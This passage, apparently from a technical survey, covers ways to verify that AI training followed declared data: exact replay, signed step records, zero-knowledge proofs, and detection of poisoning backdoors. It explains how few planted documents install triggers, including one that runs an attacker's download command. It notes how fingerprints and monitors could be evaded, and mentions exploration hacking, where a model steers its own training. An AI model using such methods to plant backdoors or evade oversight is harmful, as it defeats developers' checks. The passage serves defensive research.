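| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
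| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

In the language model, 100 steps of the attack closed a typical gap between the right and the wrong answer by only about one part in 71,000. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, an attacker would need about seven million steps of tiny accepted changes to alter a typical answer.

This is strong evidence about attacks on ordinary predictions, which depend on directions in which the loss curves, but it doesn't carry over to flat directions. The gradient profile is stricter than a weight distance in directions where the loss curves steeply, but it can't detect changes in flat ones. In the two-parameter example, adding 0.5 to w changes the gradient by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to v doesn't change it at all. The recorded and replayed gradients would be identical, so the auditor would accept the interval however large the addition to v was. A weight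 comparison with a narrow enough tolerance would detect the addition.

*OVIG* states that it covers only deviations that show up in gradients. It also excludes attacks on the optimiser state, such as a false entry in AdamW's running averages. The overhead and transfer experiments used plain gradient descent, which has no running averages. A dishonest majority of auditors could approve anything, including limits deliberately calibrated too loosely.

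### Exact replay

The alternative to measuring rounding differences is to eliminate them. The recorded and replayed parameters must then match in every digit, so any change to v within a replayed segment is visible.

Srivastava and colleagues did this by computing with more digits than the model needs and rounding after each layer. Rounding removes differences in the last digits unless a value lies almost exactly between two rounded ones. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns them into 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The log leaves out values near a whole number, because if the trainer rounded 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor who had 1.9999 and also rounded down would get 1.

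With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical models throughout training, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a language model with 117 million. Rounding and logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and the extra digits also add time. The language model's log took up about 20 megabytes per step, but the auditor needed it for only about 20 values per step.

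A dishonest trainer could misuse the log by choosing which way to round borderline values. Twenty such values allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million slightly different results for one step. The researchers argue that this would not be enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since every result still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

*OVIG* estimates that this form of exact replay adds 4.75 times as much computation as the gradient profile does and needs about 1,150 times as much storage and data transfer. These figures are for a case in which the provider trains only a small part of a model but the rounding log has to cover all of it.

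The later paper *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the log with RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took around 60% longer. *Verde* combines RepOps with a way to settle disputes. A customer gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee compares fingerprints of their checkpoints to find the first step on which they disagree, then finds the first operation that differs within that step and recomputes only that operation. This works as long as one provider is honest, but somebody has to pay for the training at least twice.

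*TAO* (2025) keeps the tolerances but sets a separate one for each operation in the network, using both mathematical bounds on rounding and measured percentiles. It likewise narrows a dispute down to one operation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, so an auditor may not need the trainer's type of GPU.

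The largest step so far in pre-training came in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can replay any step exactly on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer. Besides the order of additions inside each chip, they had to fix the order in which 48 GPUs combined their gradients, the order of the training text, the treatment of numbers very close to zero, and the random number generator. The resulting program was about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary one on the same machines.

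No volunteer can replay the whole run alone, so Donaghy and colleagues invited many people to check different parts. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a fingerprint of every step. The run has about 85,000 steps. If only one had been tampered with, volunteers who replayed 10,000 steps at random would have a 12% chance of finding it. Replaying every step of the run would rule out undeclared data and direct changes to the parameters, but not harmful documents in the published data.

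Exact replay is much faster when the trainer and the auditor use the same type of GPU and the same software. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Making the computation repeatable and recording it slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length.

Xia and colleagues use the statistics that a provider reports to decide which steps to replay. They choose most of the steps for their unusual losses and update sizes, pick the rest at random, and recompute the reported statistics during the replay. They never accept a run because its statistics look normal. In one test, a provider had reported an update of length zero, but the replay gave 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run.

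Choosing steps this way helps only if the tampering makes the reported statistics look unusual. When the provider secretly quadrupled the step size at five of 200 steps, the auditor needed to check 19 chosen steps for a 90% chance of hitting one of the five, compared with 74 steps picked at random. When the provider instead skipped five updates, the statistics mostly looked normal, and in two of three runs the auditor needed to check 92 steps, more than with random selection.

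## Training Witnesses: recording the parameters at every step

Someone can add 0.5 to the parameter v by overwriting it in memory between two training steps, or by running a step that adds 0.5 to the normal update. Replaying single steps can miss the overwriting. Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma built a system, published in September 2026 as *Training Witnesses*, that covers both cases by recording the state before and after every step. They designed it for researchers who want to prove that a model learned only from declared data and not, for example, from benchmark questions.

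### The record of a step

A signing program runs next to the training program on the trainer's own machine. For each step it records, in this order:

- fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser state before the step, and a hash of the data batch (a short code that changes if the batch does);
- fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser state after the step;
- a random number that decides whether to replay the step;
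- the result of the replay, if there is one;
- a hash of the full parameters, if the trainer saves a checkpoint.

The program signs every record together with a hash of the previous one, which links the records into a chain. It uses each signing key for only one step, then derives the next key by applying a one-way function to the current one. Someone who steals the current key therefore cannot rewrite records from earlier steps.

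The verifier needs no GPU. They read the chain and check, among other things, that each step's "after" fingerprints equal the next step's "before" fingerprints.

| Tampering | What exposes it | Share of steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting v between two steps | Parameter fingerprints don't match | All |
| Putting a false entry for v into AdamW's running average between two steps | Optimiser-state fingerprints don't match | All |
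| Running a step that adds 0.5 to v | Replay | 1% |
| Training on undeclared text within a step | Replay | 1% |
| Deleting or reordering records | The signed chain breaks | All |

The batch record also contains a short hash of every fixed-length run of consecutive tokens. A verifier can use these hashes to check whether a particular benchmark question occurred in training. Failing to find the question is evidence that it was absent only if there were no undeclared updates, so this test depends on all the others.

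### The parameter fingerprint

The program multiplies every weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q, whose columns are random directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The result, θQ, is much smaller than θ. Suppose that a row of θ consists of just w = 0.9 and v = 0, and that Q has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint of the row is

0.9·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 0.54

If someone adds 0.5 to v, it becomes

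0.9·0.6 + 0.5·0.8 = 0.94

and no longer matches the record. To keep it at 0.54, they would also have to subtract two thirds from w.

If Q has l columns, a change to a row stays hidden only if it satisfies l equations. Any l rows of a random Q are linearly independent, so no change to l or fewer entries can satisfy them all. A fingerprint of 41 numbers therefore detects any change to 41 or fewer of a row's 4,096 entries, which protects isolated parameters like v well.

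The fingerprint gives less protection to flat directions that combine many parameters. In the same row, there are 4,096 − 41 = 4,055 independent ways to change the entries without affecting the fingerprint. To exclude such changes between steps, the security proof in *Training Witnesses* assumes that the signing program makes sure each step reads the same block of memory that the previous step wrote. It doesn't rely on the fingerprint for this.

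The program takes a stricter fingerprint of the optimiser state by scrambling its numbers with fresh secret random values at every step and adding up the results. One round misses a change at most half the time, so 20 rounds miss it less than once in a million. Liu and Sharma use the projection for the parameters because nobody could recompute this stricter fingerprint later from a published model.

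### Random replay

The program records the "after" fingerprints before it decides whether to replay a step, and the decision depends on a secret that the trainer doesn't know. The trainer therefore can't restrict the tampering to steps that won't be replayed. If the program replays 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 300 invalid steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a single invalid step.

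The verifier registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, to stop trainers from repeating a run until the random choices favour them. Liu and Sharma add that cheating this way would take about 100 full training runs anyway. That estimate is roughly right for a trainer with 458 invalid steps, but a trainer with only one invalid step would need barely more than one run.

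The calculation also assumes that a replay exposes every invalid step. A replay compares the parameter fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen parameter. Undeclared text normally changes AdamW's running averages, so comparing the optimiser states reveals it. But someone could edit the parameters directly, leave the optimiser state alone and choose a change that the fingerprint can't detect. Then only the check of the one random parameter could reveal the edit. In a model with 100 million parameters, a change to 42 of them has about a four in a billion chance per step of being detected this way. The proved guarantee for such changes is therefore much weaker than 1% per step.

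### Tests on models of up to two billion parameters

Liu and Sharma first changed parameters at random in a model with 100 million parameters, and the system rejected the altered runs almost every time. They then changed particular components of the model by between 0.001% and 10%. Every change that noticeably affected the model's predictions also changed the fingerprint. But they measured the predictions on only six artificial inputs, so the test doesn't show whether an undetected change would make the model respond to a trigger.

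The data tests added, removed or substituted sequences evenly throughout the run. With 1% of steps replayed, the system detected nearly all attacks that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model, and the detection rates closely matched the predicted probabilities. Choi and colleagues' memory test missed many of the additions. Spreading the changes evenly makes them easier to detect, though. An attacker who packed them all into three steps would face a 3% chance of detection.

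The fingerprint directions are public, so an attacker can also try to optimise against them. The researchers trained a model to change its answers on one set of texts while keeping its fingerprint and its answers on another set the same. In one version of this attack, they removed from each update any part that the fingerprint could register. The system still detected every altered model they plotted, and avoiding the fingerprint made it harder to change one set of answers without changing the other. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because in exact arithmetic the version that removed parts of each update would leave no trace in the fingerprint. Its detections presumably came from rounding or other imprecision in the attack, which a more careful attacker might avoid. The paper claims security only against "trivial" attacks of this type.

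In a run of a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimiser state off the GPUs and writing the records. The researchers haven't tested the system on the thousands of GPUs that a large run needs.

### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

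Everything above depends on the signing program, which runs, like the replays, on hardware that the trainer controls. If the trainer could extract the signing key or alter the program, they could sign a perfect record of a run that never happened.

Liu and Sharma therefore ship the program in obfuscated form, scrambled so that even someone watching it run should be unable to recover its keys. They call this an engineering assumption, and their evidence for it is thin. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to use the program to produce a valid record of a run with undeclared data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. A trainer with money at stake could spend months trying, with stronger tools. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not commission a professional security audit. They also describe their protection against changes to the surrounding Python code, which shares memory with the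 trainer's own, as "best-effort".

Other assumptions are easier to check. The verifier must know the starting parameters, because replaying the training steps would not reveal a backdoor already in them. The declared training rule must also be small, because a large program could contain hidden training data. The system measures the rule's size, but it lets the trainer keep the rule secret and publish only its hash. A secret rule that adds 0.0000005 to v at every step would pass every replay, because it is the declared rule. A verifier who cares about backdoors should therefore insist on reading the rule. The system also does not reject declared text that is harmful.

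### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training, which is a cryptographic proof, can remove the need for the trusted program. The trainer uses it to convince a verifier that a step followed the declared rule, without revealing anything else about the parameters or data.

The trainer first commits to the parameters and data by publishing fingerprints of them. They then write every addition and multiplication in the step as an equation between whole numbers, and combine these equations into a few polynomials. If the step is correct, certain polynomials are identical. The trainer shows that they agree at a random point chosen after the commitment. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and many systems choose from about 2²⁵⁶ points, so a false step practically never passes. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, such as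 exponentials, the trainer uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that each pair they used is in the table.

Proofs of every step would catch even a single addition to v, but they take a lot of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) and *zkDL* (2023) both proved complete training steps for networks with ten million parameters. Later work turned to LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a language model and trains only small added matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved such steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times for a similar method.

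| System | What it trains | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA matrices in models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA matrices | 17 to 31 seconds |

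The top two systems differ so much partly because they prove different kinds of network. The 15-minute figure comes from later papers, and an early version of the work gave 22 minutes. The verifier needs only about a tenth of a second to check the proof for the image classifier, however many steps the run had.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as much work as running it, partly because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. For a model with seven billion parameters, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory per step, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time to fit on one GPU. The provers measured in the paper also convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point fractions first, so they don't reproduce the GPU's rounding. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the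 trainer's work in existing schemes grows in proportion to the number of steps. At four minutes each, 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take about four weeks to prove on one GPU, and pre-training updates every parameter, not just a few small matrices.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by proving only the finished model's loss on some texts. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the texts, and the trainer then proves the loss on them. The main operations take an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of the length of the training run. But the proof doesn't show which updates produced the model and, like other tests of the loss, would usually miss a change to v.

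### A proposal for the largest models

In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for long runs on models with billions of parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang disputed this in June 2026 in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Their design, like *Training Witnesses*, records every step and checks a sample.

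Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting parameters and a description of one step. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of numbers in each layer at every step. The auditor installs a device on the network cables that hashes the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent records of a computation that never happened. Once the records are final, the auditor picks steps at random. The trainer repeats them on ordinary GPUs and proves in zero knowledge that the results fit the records, including the GPU's rounding.

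Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because forcing GPUs to give repeatable results slows them down. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The 2% to 10% estimate covers only ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, along with thousands of smaller ones that each check a single operation or a few layers. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, and a single tampered step would still go undetected 99% of the time, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

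Even a "full" proof checks only 4,605 random entries of each large matrix product. This is practically certain to reveal errors if 1% of the entries are wrong, but it can easily miss a single wrong entry. The proof must also sample the parameters, because the budget for a step is about 26 trillion equations and AdamW's square root and division alone would need 162 trillion for 405 billion parameters. In a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, a sample of 4,605 entries would include v about once in 58,000 attempts. The simple fingerprint θQ is the better check for an isolated parameter.

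The main advantage over *Training Witnesses* is that nobody has to trust an obfuscated program, but somebody does have to trust the network device, which can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. The larger problem is that nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass with the GPU's own rounding, which nobody has done even for a million-parameter language model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively ranks zero-knowledge proofs second, behind repeating the computation on isolated machines.

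Faulty processors could also cause both designs to reject honest runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect at least 100 silent errors in a run of this size. If 120 steps contained an error that the replays did not reproduce, a system that replays 1% of steps would have a 70% chance of finding a mismatch and rejecting the run. ByteDance's figures suggest only about five incidents in ten million GPU-hours, but one defective GPU can corrupt many steps. Telling such errors from deliberate changes is one of the 13 open problems.

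## Planted documents: harmful training through correct gradients

Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page may get a document into the declared data. If training on the document gives the model a backdoor, the resulting updates are still legitimate, because the declared rule produces them from the declared data. This attack, called data poisoning, requires no access to the machines, the parameters or the gradients.

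### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data.

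The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Gibberish can be measured even in a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each point, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

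With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

The researchers tested no numbers of planted documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum could still differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5, which is small compared with the difference in clean data. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of planted ones.

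The two-parameter example shows how the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose the loss on a planted document is lowest when v is 0.5, so its slope for v is v − 0.5, while the slope for every clean document is still zero. With a step size of 0.1, a batch of ten documents that includes one planted document moves v one hundredth of the remaining distance to 0.5. After 100 planted documents v is 0.32, and after 250 it is 0.46, however many clean batches come in between.

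Real clean data, however, can affect a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

More complicated behaviour may require far more planted data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence after a fixed trigger needed fewer than 900 fine-tuning examples. With the same training method, a hidden loyalty to a particular party took about 60,000 examples and still appeared in only 70% to 77% of the cases where it should have.

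### Backdoors that survive further training

Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted text, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address.

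The backdoor survived, especially in the largest model. When a request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of such requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

These numbers look high because a single success in 32 attempts is enough to count. An agent that produced the command in 8% of attempts would have a 93% chance of producing it at least once in 32. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That reasoning is sound for a command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

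Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the poisoned models did about as well on benchmarks as clean ones.

The planted text in the main experiment was 100 million tokens, about 240 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still occasionally produced the command when planted text made up only 0.0005% of the training data, which is about 500,000 tokens and close to Souly and colleagues' total.

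### Why an exact replay approves the run

Suppose a monitor replays every step of such a run and compares the results digit by digit. When the replay reaches a batch with a planted document, it loads the same document, computes the same slope for v and gets the same update. A zero-knowledge proof of the step would be valid for the same reason. The signed records in *Training Witnesses* would correctly show that the document was in the declared data, and would become useful once somebody suspected that document.

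Comparing workers could help in the simplest case, where only one worker's batch contains a planted document. All the other workers send zero for v, and the trimmed mean discards the one nonzero value. But it would also discard anything else that the model could learn from only one worker's batch at that step, such as the meaning of a rare word.

A monitor can also read the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* had a language model rate training samples for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the samples were poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted. When 3.1% were poisoned, one of the top three was. Ratings like these can give a human reviewer a good place to start, but these counts are very small, and 3.1% is almost 20,000 times the share of planted text in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

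### Turning a false gradient into data

A proof of correct computation forces an attacker to send gradients that come from some dataset. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, this requirement hardly restricts the attacker.

Their theorem concerns a form of federated learning in which every user n has data Dₙ and a personal model θₙ, while the server keeps a shared model ρ. Training minimises

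Σ L(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where L measures how badly a personal model fits its user's data and R is a penalty for differing from the shared model, for example the squared distance. In each round, users send the server the gradient of their penalty with respect to ρ. The theorem assumes that

- every user's loss L is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck;
- the step size is constant;
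- R is one of three common penalties based on distance;
- anyone who supplies enough honest data almost certainly gets a personal model very close to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users supply;
- the attacker's false gradients settle down to a fixed value.

Under these conditions, a user can drive the shared model to a chosen target with false gradients if and only if they can bring it as close as they like to that target with a suitable dataset.

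The proof replaces the false gradient with a false personal model, and then the false model with data. Suppose there is only one parameter, R is (ρ − θₙ)², and four honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 9, 10, 10 and 11. The shared model, ρ, is their average, 10. A fifth user wants it to be 0. When ρ = 0, the honest gradients, 2(ρ − θₙ), are −18, −20, −20 and −22, which add up to −80, so a false gradient of 80 would hold the shared model at 0.

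A personal model of −40 produces this gradient, because 2·(0 + 40) = 80. To get such a model, the user makes up many questions and answers them as a model with the value −40 would. Training on this data, with correct gradients at every step, brings the personal model close to −40 and the shared model close to (9 + 10 + 10 + 11 − 40)/5 = 0.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. A dishonest user wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The researchers converted the false gradient into 2,000 mislabelled images, which corrupted the model despite the 60,000 honest ones. But false gradients failed when the penalty grew with the distance instead of its square, because this limits the length of any gradient that a user can plausibly send.

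Because of the equivalence, earlier impossibility results also apply to planted data. If F of N users are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models. With 12 dishonest users out of 51, this bound is 31% of that difference. As with false gradients, disagreement among honest users helps the attacker.

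The theorem mostly does not apply to deep networks. Swapping two neurons in a network changes its parameters but not its function, so even unlimited data cannot single out one set of parameters. The theorem does apply when someone fine-tunes only the last layer, if the attacker can create inputs that produce the required values in the layer before it. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that for some data, the worst false gradients make a model generalise strictly worse than any planted data could. Proofs of correct computation can therefore reduce the harm an attacker can do, because they rule out false gradients.

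Proofs that the calculations were correct still don't show where the data came from. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a dishonest user can hand over the entire dataset, prove that every calculation was right and insist that the data is sincere. In content moderation, for instance, people honestly disagree about which words are abusive, so rejecting unusual answers would silence minorities.

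### Clean data in a harmful order

A dataset with no planted documents can still do harm if an attacker controls the order of its batches. Suppose two batches have losses of (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, x starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Training on the first batch and then the second moves x to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the opposite order, x ends at 0.01. The difference is small, but an attacker who chooses the order at every step can make such differences add up.

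Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that a harmful order of training data can slow training, undo its progress or insert a backdoor. Moving unaltered examples between batches reduced small image classifiers to guessing. Changing only the order of whole batches did less damage and barely affected a small classifier of news articles. For the backdoors, the attacker also chose which examples to repeat or leave out.

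All of this would pass a replay that takes the data order from the trainer's log, but it would fail one that derives the order from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, as Choi and colleagues proposed.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that a model aware of this could steer its updates by choosing which answers to give.

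### Clean examples that make weak poison work

A developer might test suspicious data by training a copy of the model on it and looking for a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which this test finds no backdoor, and one appears only when the model is trained on the same data mixed with harmless examples.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German. Earlier work had shown that such lists can still pass a habit on to another copy of the same model, but a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users,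 the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, and even 20 times as many planted lists produced at most 4%. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the effect disappeared.

They found the same pattern in three other experiments. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

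| Planted examples | Unwanted behaviour | Planted examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit a flawed grading rule | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

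Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every planted list contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name), so training could link German to either. It links German to the task because that takes a smaller change to the parameters. This link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. If the training data also includes clean lists, which contain the task without the name or German, training links German to the name instead.

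With nₚ planted and n꜀ clean examples, the share of the habit that the copy shows in response to the name is

1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists a link to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 planted lists alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 raises this to 76%. If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and the result stays at 3%. This fits another experiment, in which replacing the clean lists with general instructions produced no German.

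The formula is only a rough guide. It implies that planted examples alone never have much effect, but a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned German from 50,000 of them. It also leaves out the optimiser, even though the German backdoor appeared with AdamW and not with plain gradient descent.

These results show a problem with judging updates one at a time. An update from a planted batch may be harmless at the parameters where a monitor tests it, and an update from a clean batch will look harmless. The backdoor comes from applying both kinds of update in sequence. A system like Gauntlet, which measures the effect of each contribution separately, could approve every update. A developer could also produce the same mixture by accident, without any attacker, by training one model on the outputs of several specialised models.

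It is not yet clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on data they had constructed, and they didn't test pre-training. Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it weakened poison in other studies. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other marks of origin before combining data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

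### Watching the difference between two checkpoints

If neither the computation nor the individual documents reveal the backdoor, a monitor can still examine how training changed the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from, without needing the training data or the trigger.

For certain weight matrices in each layer, they subtract the old matrix from the new one and split the difference ΔW into simple parts, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

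ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and adds something to the layer's output in one direction u, with strength σ. For example, if ΔW has the rows (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.3), it has a single part, with σ = 0.5, v = (0, 1) and u = (0.8, 0.6). The fine-tuned layer then adds something in the direction (0.8, 0.6) whenever the second input is active.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. As the model processes text, they measure the cosine similarity between its internal activations and each direction. Ordinary conversations establish a normal range. If that range is −0.2 to 0.4, the monitor flags an input that produces a similarity of 0.9.

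Recording a larger number of ordinary conversations reduces false alarms. After n − 1 of them, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations, this bound is 2%.

The researchers tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present.

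| Training of the backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction says that the method flags at least 93% of the model's answers to triggered prompts in all nine setups, but in the paper's own results the figure for the setup in the second row is 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in ordinary conversations. With rarer words, the monitor flagged 53% of the prompts and 70% of the answers.

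A false alarm rate of 0.5% is low for a research result, but it means 5,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The monitor can respond automatically, by triggering a refusal or removing the suspicious direction from the activations, so nobody has to investigate each alarm. Still, some users would get a refusal or an altered answer because of a false alarm.

The monitor finds a backdoor only when somebody uses it, so it cannot show before release that a model has none. It also needs a clean earlier checkpoint. If planted documents entered during pre-training, both checkpoints may contain the backdoor, and it may largely cancel out when one set of weights is subtracted from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the weights themselves, which requires no earlier checkpoint. This worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

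### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Two later studies tried to find backdoors in fine-tuned models without waiting for a triggered input. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) took the strongest directions from the weight difference and translated them into a list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

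The experiments used a four-billion-parameter model and five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. Each of the six resulting models also had a version trained to hide any trace of the backdoor on ordinary prompts, making 12 cases. In 11 of them, the best method of translating the directions into words ranked a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten. For the unmodified whale backdoor, comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked just as well, ranking a whale word first. For the hidden version, that comparison ranked the best whale word 8,582nd, while the weight difference still ranked one first.

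The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise them in a list. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that some apparent successes were false. In one case, words of refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so their rank showed only that the training had involved refusals. No method withstood both evasions the researchers tried. Weight-based methods still worked on the hidden versions, but an attacker could defeat them by rearranging the network's internal units without changing what it computes. Zhong and Raghunathan had already acknowledged this weakness, adding that the unusually large weight difference would expose such an attacker.

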